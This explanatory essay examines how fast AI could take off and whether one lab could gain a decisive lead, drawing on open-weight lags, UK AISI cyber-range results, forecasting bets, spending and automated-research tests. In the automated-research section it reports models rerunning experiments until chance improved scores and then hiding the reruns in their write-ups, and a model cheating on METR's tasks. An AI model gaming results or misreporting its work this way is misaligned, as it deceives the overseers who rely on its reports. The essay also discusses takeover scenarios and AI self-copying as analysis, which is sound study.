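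Leads have shortened partly because everyone moves faster. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Together, these trends multiply the leader's effective computing power by about eleven each year. A rival three months behind therefore has a little over half the leader's effective computing power, and a rival a year behind has about an eleventh, so even a three-month lead can be large.

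### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone with enough computers can run the models. The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one roughly measures how long a few companies keep a capability to themselves. The leading company's lead is usually shorter than this delay, because other closed laboratories tend to catch up before open-weight developers do.

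*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight release's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, was 175 days behind. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

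The 93-day figure illustrates a weakness of measuring lags in days. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and 29 more days had passed by 3 December. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which raised the best closed score to 368, against Kimi's 337. The lag would have been 93 days even if Fable 5.2 had scored 1,000, because the method counts days since a closed model first reached Kimi's score. A lag in days can therefore stay short while the leader makes an enormous jump. We can learn about that jump from the lag only later, when we see how long rivals take to match it.

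Estimates of how far open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of three months on its general index. It says the gap in scores is similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. The lag was longer on cyberattack tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the leading open-weight model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found lags of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions.

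Some observers think the lag has always been longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts it at 6 to 18 months and calls it remarkable that laboratories with much smaller budgets have kept it so stable. On SemiAnalysis's composite of four tests, Llama 2 scored 40 in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. But by December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

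Followers may also be quick because leaders sell access to their models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, many people believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, though several of them deny it. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against it, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. The article suggests that these measures, together with tighter American controls on chips, could increase the lag to nine months. If so, the length of a lead depends partly on how much the leader lets others see, and a laboratory that stopped selling access could stay ahead for longer even if the field were just as crowded.

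The closed laboratories are much closer to one another. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis only at its most expensive setting, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. One setting lower, the leading models were tied at 62 points. Tom's Hardware gives top scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi, the best open-weight model, so on this index the closed leaders were several times farther from Kimi than from one another.

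### A test that one model always failed and the next always passed

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that looks like a large jump in a very crowded field. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while the two later models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

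The models had to take over the network's research section, starting without a password. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, but said "It was solved the first time we used it" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). It also reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen before.

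Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards, no human defenders, an important Windows protection that was switched off, and a router fault that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but they do not explain the difference between the models unless GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at exploiting the same openings.

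A pass-or-fail score can turn steady improvement into a jump. Suppose a break-in has five obstacles, and that the agent has time for 50 independent tries at each. If a single try succeeds with probability $q$, the whole attack succeeds with probability

$$\left(1-(1-q)^{50}\right)^5$$

| Success rate of a single try | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 4% | 50% |
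| 8% | 93% |

The success rate of a single try doubles from row to row, which would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while the chance of complete success rises from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. An evaluator who tested only a model that succeeds on 1 per cent of tries and its successor at 8 per cent would record that the first never completes the task and the second nearly always does. Real tries are not independent, since a model that misunderstands an obstacle may fail at it 50 times, but the example shows why scores on long tasks often change suddenly.

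AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, allows a direct comparison between full completions and partial progress because AISI counted how many of its 32 steps each model finished. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, which raised the best completion rate from zero to 30 per cent. But Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a simulated industrial plant that no model had solved before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

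Graded tests also show a smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest group. This is a big improvement for one step between models, and Irregular calls it sharp, but success roughly doubled on the medium and hard challenges, which is very different from going from never succeeding to always succeeding.

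Whether this was a discontinuity depends on the earlier trend, which was already steep. AISI measures *time horizons*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon for cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. At the faster rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a ten-year jump, the minimum that AI Impacts recorded, would require an almost fifty-million-fold increase. Measuring jumps in years therefore makes a fast-moving field look continuous, as it does for transistors, and no plausible new model could qualify as a discontinuity.

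The pass-or-fail score is sometimes the one that matters, because a company is in a very different position when an attacker controls its network than when the attacker has only partly broken in.

Zero Energy is weak evidence about leads, because AISI had not yet tried it on other laboratories' models. The Last Ones is better evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish that network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also thought these skills were a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, any laboratory that improves its general models will soon have similar cyber abilities, and one laboratory's lead in them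 should last no longer than its general lead. AISI was more cautious about open-weight models. It found that their lag on cyber tasks had narrowed from its 2025 level of 6 to 10 months, but warned that this did not show whether they would repeat the more recent jumps.

### Mathematical proofs in autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI produced major mathematical results that were released one day apart. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems, using a proof an internal Anthropic model had found. The next day OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

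These were very large steps in a heavily funded field, and they are evidence against the expectation that AI's mathematical achievements would arrive gradually. Pass-or-fail scoring explains some of the suddenness. A proof with one unrepaired gap does not count, so a model that gets most of the way through a hundred hard problems gets no credit, while a somewhat more reliable model may solve many of them at once. The results are still just as important, because mathematicians also care about complete proofs.

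The timing suggests that neither company was far ahead of the other, but it isn't conclusive. The companies solved different problems, and a company that already has a proof can choose when to publish it. One company's announcement may prompt the other to publish sooner. A better comparison would give both companies' models the same unsolved problems on the same day.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

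Most of the lags above compare public releases, but companies have their models for some time before releasing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. OpenAI also published a warning about Astra while the model was still unreleased. Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability, which includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public models at that point would have underestimated its capabilities.

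A company's true lead equals its public lead plus the time it kept its model private, minus the time its rival kept its own private. Suppose one company releases a model two months before a rival matches it. If the company had kept its model private for seven months and the rival for only one, the real lead was eight months. If those delays were swapped, the rival was actually four months ahead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training to the public release of Claude 3 Opus would give OpenAI a lead of about 19 months, though Anthropic had also kept its model private for some unknown time.

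Unreleased models matter most when a company can benefit from them without selling anything, for example by using them in its own research. Competition for customers encourages firms to release models soon, so outsiders can learn a good deal about who is ahead in a crowded market. They learn much less if safety concerns delay releases or if a model is worth more to its owner when kept secret. Outside evaluators who see models before release, as AISI often does, can narrow this gap in knowledge.

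### The gold medal bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast they disagreed on that would be settled by the end of 2025. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at any contest from 2022 to 2025 at 8 per cent at most. Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. They staked no money, but Christiano proposed that if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit, the amount given for assigning the outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster did.

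In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. They took up to three days on a problem, while students have a few hours. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35, enough for gold, within the students' time limits. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. A prediction market on whether an AI would win gold resolved yes, with Christiano's agreement, so Yudkowsky won their bet.

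Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and to prevent arguments he wrote down in advance a rule for choosing that problem. Under the rule, the hardest problem in 2024 was number 3, which DeepMind's systems failed to solve. They did solve number 6, which only five students had fully solved. In 2025 the hardest was number 6, which both companies' models failed to solve. His forecast was therefore right as written, but his rule happened to exclude the most impressive result, DeepMind's solution to number 6 in 2024.

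He had said that losing would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he also thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress in crowded fields is continuous, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer and there was practically no trend to extend. That seems fair for 2021. By 2025 the contest had become a target for rich companies, and two of them reached gold together, as the claim about crowding predicts. Their announcements don't show how far apart they were, though, because the contest takes place only once a year. A company that was ready in August 2024 would have won its medal on the same day as one that was ready a week before the 2025 contest.

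### Revenue from coding models

In the 2021 dialogue, Christiano made a more relevant forecast, about models that write code. OpenAI had just released Codex, the first such model to attract wide attention. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, and he expected further jumps and outside imitators. Christiano thought Codex was an impressive demonstration but nearly useless. He expected such models to become gradually more valuable, with revenue climbing quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then doubling every year.

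Christiano's path, which doubles yearly from $10 million in 2021, reaches $320 million in 2026. Actual coding revenue is many times higher. Anthropic's Claude Code alone reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by late 2025, about six months after its general release. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's total annualized revenue in 2026 at more than $65 billion and credits it to coding and similar tasks. If only a tenth of that came from coding, coding revenue would be $6.5 billion, about twenty times Christiano's path, and would have doubled about every six months since 2021.

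He was badly wrong about the rate, in the direction Yudkowsky would have chosen. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product like Codex. But he deserves only modest credit for the outcome, because he also said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years.

The pattern of growth supports Christiano's view more than the amount does. Useful coding assistants were on sale for years before agents could complete whole tasks, and sales rose through several generations of products from Microsoft, the start-up Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI. No company went from an unknown prototype to a trillion-dollar business. Claude Code's first year was a jump if we treat command-line agents as their own field, but a period of fast growth in a longer rise if we count everything programmers buy from AI companies.

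Christiano also thought that the chipmaker Nvidia, which he estimated sold its AI chips at ten times their cost, could not keep that markup because rivals such as Google would catch up. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and suggested TSMC for comparison. By late 2025, Nvidia's share price had risen about eightfold since the dialogue, and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's lead did not depend on any sudden breakthrough, and it had lasted through more than four years of heavy spending by large firms on competing chips.

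## Economic size, research spending and forecasts of AI takeoff

Nvidia's lead was very valuable, but its sales equalled only about 0.2% of world output. People who fear that one actor will dominate have in mind a much larger lead, one that would let a single project outproduce or overpower everyone else combined. Christiano's economic argument against this scenario starts from the size of the rest of the world economy, which the project would have to beat.

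### The argument from scale

Suppose the AI industry has spent $2 trillion on research and a newcomer has spent $20 billion. To match the industry's results, the newcomer must get a hundred times as much from each dollar. Christiano expects the industry to have spent about that much by the time AI can transform the world. He thinks DeepMind could leap ahead in Go because its rivals were mostly single programmers, and that nobody will be able to leap ahead of an industry that has already spent trillions.

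The argument also depends on a limit to the returns from research. Christiano would accept a tenfold return for a project selected because it succeeded. A $10 billion project with that return would be worth $100 billion, less than 0.1% of annual world output. To be worth a full year of world output, it would have to return more than 10,000 times its cost.

The chance of such a return depends on the shape of the distribution. If returns follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, about one project in a million returns at least 10,000 times as much as the least successful ones. With an exponent of 1, it is one in 10,000, and with an exponent of 0.5, one in 100. If the world starts 10,000 research projects a year, it should see such a success about once a century with an exponent of 1.5, once a year with 1, and a hundred times a year with 0.5. Such successes have not been as frequent as the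 last rate implies, but it is harder to tell which of the other two is closer to the truth. Bitcoin cost almost nothing and returned a far larger multiple than 10,000. There is no obvious precedent for a multiple that large on a budget already in the billions.

### Spending since 2021

In the 2021 dialogue, Christiano estimated annual spending at about $10 billion on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting on something more like trillions later. Spending on AI research soon far exceeded his estimate. OpenAI alone spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, a higher annual rate than he had estimated for the whole field. Hardware research has grown more slowly. Nvidia's research budget rose from about $5 billion in the financial year ending in January 2022 to about $13 billion three years later.

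Companies spent much more on buying and housing the chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $130 billion in 2021 and about $400 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 they planned to invest around $650 billion that year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and much of the equipment serves customers rather than researchers. The totals are still a fair rough measure of the investment a newcomer would have to compete with, and they support Christiano's forecast that people would invest heavily in AI before it became powerful enough to transform the world.

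Research spending across the industry as a whole has not jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, the change that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view. The four companies' investment rose by about two thirds in 2025, and their plans for 2026 implied a rise of a little over half. They invested less in 2025 than in the previous four years combined.

Spending inside a company can shift much faster than this. Zvi, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, quotes an OpenAI statement that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI noted that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. But they do show that spending on one method can jump while a field's total spending rises smoothly, and Yudkowsky expects the decisive method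 to be a small part of a large field.

### What a budget does not limit

A project's cost does not limit its physical effects, as the particle collider in the Technology X exchange illustrates. The Large Hadron Collider cost roughly $5 billion to build, less than a hundredth of a per cent of a year's world output, but physicists judged its safety by working out what its collisions could do. The scale argument therefore works best as a limit on how much a project can build or sell. It is much less informative about harm a project could do cheaply, for example by copying itself onto other people's computers or designing a disease.

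Yudkowsky objected that weaker AI systems may not earn the profits they are supposed to earn before stronger ones arrive. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it. A company close to building a world-ending AI might have the technology for a true self-driving car, he said, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. On this view, rivals and investors would get no signal from a weaker system that exists but earns nothing.

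Christiano answered that AI could still be useful in making factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and data centres, and that every country was unlikely to forbid it. The growth of coding revenue supports him for software, where a company can sell a new model as soon as it is ready. But Yudkowsky had already made an exception for lightly regulated products such as Codex, so this growth is consistent with both views. Christiano eventually concluded that Yudkowsky didn't expect an obscure developer to suddenly produce a very profitable model, even if one could suddenly produce a model that ended the world. If he was right, revenue is a poor test of their disagreement.

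### Large budgets and few firms

Heavy spending does not guarantee many competitors. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Costs grow more slowly because chips get cheaper. But if the cost of the largest run grew 2.5-fold a year while the field's total spending grew 1.6-fold, the number of such runs the field could afford would fall by more than a third each year. A field could then be the best funded in history and still have only a few leading teams.

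In the simpler form of the race model, the winner's expected lead is one divided by the combined success rate of everyone else. If a field's total effort would solve a problem in a month on average, the winner's expected lead is about one month when that effort is split equally among a hundred firms, 1.25 months among five, and two months between two. Concentrating the effort in five firms therefore lengthens the lead much less than concentrating it in one. A winner with 90 per cent of the field's effort would be ahead by ten months on average.

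The share of effort outside the leading firm is therefore more useful for judging leads than the number of firms. But the model leaves out some dangers of having few firms. Five laboratories are likely to try fewer approaches than a hundred, and two mergers or one government order could reduce the five to three.

### AI that does AI research

One firm's share of the effort could change quickly if AI did the research. If one of the five equal firms built AI that made its research ten times as fast and did not share it, its share of the field's effort would rise from 20 to 71 per cent, and so would its chance of winning. Its expected lead would still be about five and a half weeks, because the other four would work at the same speed as before. But in those weeks it would do as much research as it used to do in a year. A single firm could therefore undo the effect of a crowd without outspending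 it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research effort in general is heading for such a change. They estimate that human research effort is growing by less than 5 per cent a year and that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grows by 4 per cent a year, AI effort growing 500 times as fast would increase by 2,000 per cent, or 21-fold, each year. If AI now does 1 per cent as much research as humans, at those rates it would do about a fifth as much after one year, an equal amount after eighteen months and four times as much after two years. The growth is continuous, but someone who checked only every two years would see AI go from negligible to dominant. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress would probably happen in less than ten years.

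Davidson's model treats work as a list of tasks that AI takes over one after another as computing power grows and algorithms improve. Each research task that AI takes over brings the next one sooner. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of all cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. He guesses that getting from the first to the second would take about 10,000 times more *effective computing power*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years. The model follows the field as a whole and not individual firms, so it can forecast a short takeoff but not who would be ahead.

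Christiano accepts the feedback and expects it to build up in stages, with AI first doubling the speed of all AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He thought a hard takeoff would instead be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. A neglected use of AI would then suddenly become crowded, with powerful systems already available.

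Bottlenecks would slow the process. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. If research consisted of sixty tasks that took equal time, and AI did thirty of them instantly, research would go only twice as fast. With fifty it would go six times as fast, and with fifty-nine, sixty times as fast. Automating tasks at a steady rate would therefore speed up research most near the end. Christiano doubts the last step would be so sharp, because he expects people to stop being much of a bottleneck some time before AI replaces them entirely.

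Extra AI workers may also be less independent than extra people. Copies of one model have the same training and probably share many blind spots. If the correlation between any two copies' results were 0.5, any number of copies would amount to at most two independent efforts. Copies would still be very useful for carrying out a known plan, but they would be worse than a crowd of different people at finding an idea that everyone had missed.

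### How much AI research AI can do now

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits that picture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently found. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model on lessons from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model in the main test had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to find ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

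OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement, or 35 per cent before accounting for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper did better but still fell short of SDPO's result, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too.

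This test covered only one discovery, and its models were a generation behind the best ones by the time the results came out. Owen and Bye also expect that models a year older would have done far worse. But a second study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, supports the same conclusion. It gave agents two research questions that the original researchers had not yet published, and those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

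AI does much better when success is easy to measure. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which a weak model had to train a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method from 0 to 1 by how much of the stronger model's ability it recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different vague starting direction, reached 0.97 after five more days for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its own commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

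*An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a similar comparison using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep improvement, a training method called Muon, came from original human research and cut training time by 21 per cent. In a separate task, an AI system made a piece of chip code more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task said the AI's strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

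Companies say that AI already does much of their routine research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans made a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It added that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. If Anthropic is right, the first firm to automate research would speed up the small steps before the large ones, so its progress would be faster but no more uneven.

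The amount of work that AI can do alone is growing fast. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of the length of task a model can complete half the time. This length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months. Recent models have made it harder to measure. Buntz's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) reports that METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR trusted none of these figures, but concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's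 own tasks.

### When a short lead is long enough

If AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months could matter more than it does now. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a company could overpower everyone else even in a gradual takeoff. He thought that for much of history a 30-year lead in technology would not have been enough to dominate the world, but that it probably would have been during and after the Industrial Revolution. He inferred that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. If takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead falls to between about four months and three years. The most recent gaps between leading AI companies are two to four months, near the bottom of that range.

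Christiano's schedule, in which the speed of research doubles after 12 months, then 6, then 3, illustrates how this would work. If the periods keep halving, their total approaches 24 months. The table compares a leader on this schedule with a rival that follows the same path four months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's research speed | Rival's research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 times | Unchanged |
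| 18 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 23.25 | 32 times | 4 times |

The lead stays at four months, but the leader's speed advantage grows from twofold to eightfold. No real process can follow this schedule for long, because experiments take time and chips are scarce, but a few steps would be enough to matter.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The table assumes that the rival learns nothing from anyone else. A lead then stays the same length in time, like the gap between two cars that accelerate up the same ramp three seconds apart. If most new ideas are public, everyone speeds up together and the lead shrinks.

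Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. The leader now gains 100 ideas a year, and the rival gets only the public ones. If the leader finds 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and keeps them secret, it will have 60 secret ideas after three years. The rival, now gaining 90 a year, could close that gap in eight months. If the leader finds 30 per cent itself, its lead after three years falls to about 21 months. To stay three years ahead, it would have to find about 45 per cent. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead.

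The leader's share of research therefore matters more than the length of its current lead, which fits the result from the race model. Kokotajlo listed other factors on both sides. A company that hides its ideas loses sales, and spies and departing staff carry secrets away. But a known leader attracts talent and investment, and large companies can lobby for rules that keep others out. He agreed with a reader that spying and leaks would probably not speed up as much as AI research, which would make secrets easier to keep.

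Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this will take less time as progress accelerates, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company could gain control of a government through lobbying and persuasion instead of fighting it, and that small groups have often taken over large institutions.

Governments may also be slower to react than rivals, because faster research does not make politicians think faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A rival laboratory with its own research AI can keep up with that pace, but a legislature would struggle. A company could therefore be only a few weeks ahead of its rivals and still move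 too fast for anyone outside the industry to do much about it.

### A small team with a new method

Byrnes's scenario avoids the scale argument because money hardly matters in it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he points out that the outer layer of the human brain is roughly one structure repeated about 100 million times, and that its design has to fit into a fairly small set of genes. The same unmodified brain learned to farm, do science and build rockets. He infers that a fairly simple and very general way of learning exists and that nobody has found it yet. He expects language models never to be that general, however much companies spend on them.

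He expects that once somebody finds the method, one ordinary gaming graphics card will be enough to train an AI to human level. He thinks going from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond humans would take between zero and 30 person-years of work, over at most two calendar years. At $1 million per person-year, 30 person-years would cost $30 million, about one twenty-thousandth of what the four large companies planned to invest in 2026.

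Byrnes expects such a short path because of how he thinks the two kinds of system learn. Language models become useful quickly because they learn mostly by imitating human text, but this also limits how capable they can become. A system that learns for itself doesn't have this help, so the long, difficult stage comes before it can do anything impressive. Byrnes compares such a system with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more.

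He also argues that the cheaper version would earn nothing, because a team that needs hardly any computing power does not need investors, and its engineers would do better to improve the system than to sell it. If so, Christiano's six months of enormous profits would never happen, even if no regulator intervened.

A gradualist can reply that AI's advantages over people, such as speed, size and copying, would arrive before human-level ability and make up for other weaknesses, so progress would be spread out. Byrnes answers that something must then be slow to fix, and he can't see what it would be. This is the weakest part of his case, because nobody knows what the method is, and people usually discover the obstacles to a technology by trying to build it. One researcher who disagreed with him expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, and said this estimate did not depend much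 on today's language models being the final design.

Since 2025, language models have mostly proved more capable than Byrnes expected. He thought they would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine, but in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had worked on for years. His argument that another method exists does not depend on that expectation, but the more existing AI can do, the smaller the leap any successor would make.

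His scenario also would not necessarily produce a long lead. He estimates that tens of thousands of actors could train such a system once they knew how, so the first team's advantage would depend on keeping the method secret and using it before others learned it.

### Stated probabilities

Several forecasters have put numbers on a sudden or fast takeoff, but they define it differently.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Probability |
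|---|---|---|
| Sempere, 2020 | A large discontinuity in AI | About 30% |
| Christiano, 2021 | A one-year doubling of world output without a complete four-year doubling first | About 30% |
| Christiano, 2021 | The more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expects | 10–20% |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from doing 20% to 100% of cognitive work in under three months | About 10% |
| Davidson, 2023 | The same in under a year | About 25% |
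| Davidson, 2023 | The same in under three years | About 50% |

None of these figures is the probability that one actor gets far ahead. A one-year takeoff would count as fast even if five companies stayed level, and a ten-year takeoff would not count as fast even if one company dominated it.

Christiano questioned whether his figures showed especially high confidence. He gave a similar 10 to 20 per cent to each of several other strange outcomes, including no AI-driven transformation. He had also said that losing the Olympiad bet would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He lost, so by that estimate he should now think fast and slow takeoffs about equally likely, unless other evidence has moved him back.

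Davidson considered his figure for under three months especially uncertain. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated that if AI fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

The nearest forecast that anyone can check concerns the start of this process. Google DeepMind has defined two levels at which its models would greatly speed up or automate AI research, and it reports whether each new model reaches them. In October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimated a roughly 31 per cent chance that DeepMind will report reaching one of them by the end of 2027. DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon listed both levels as not reached.
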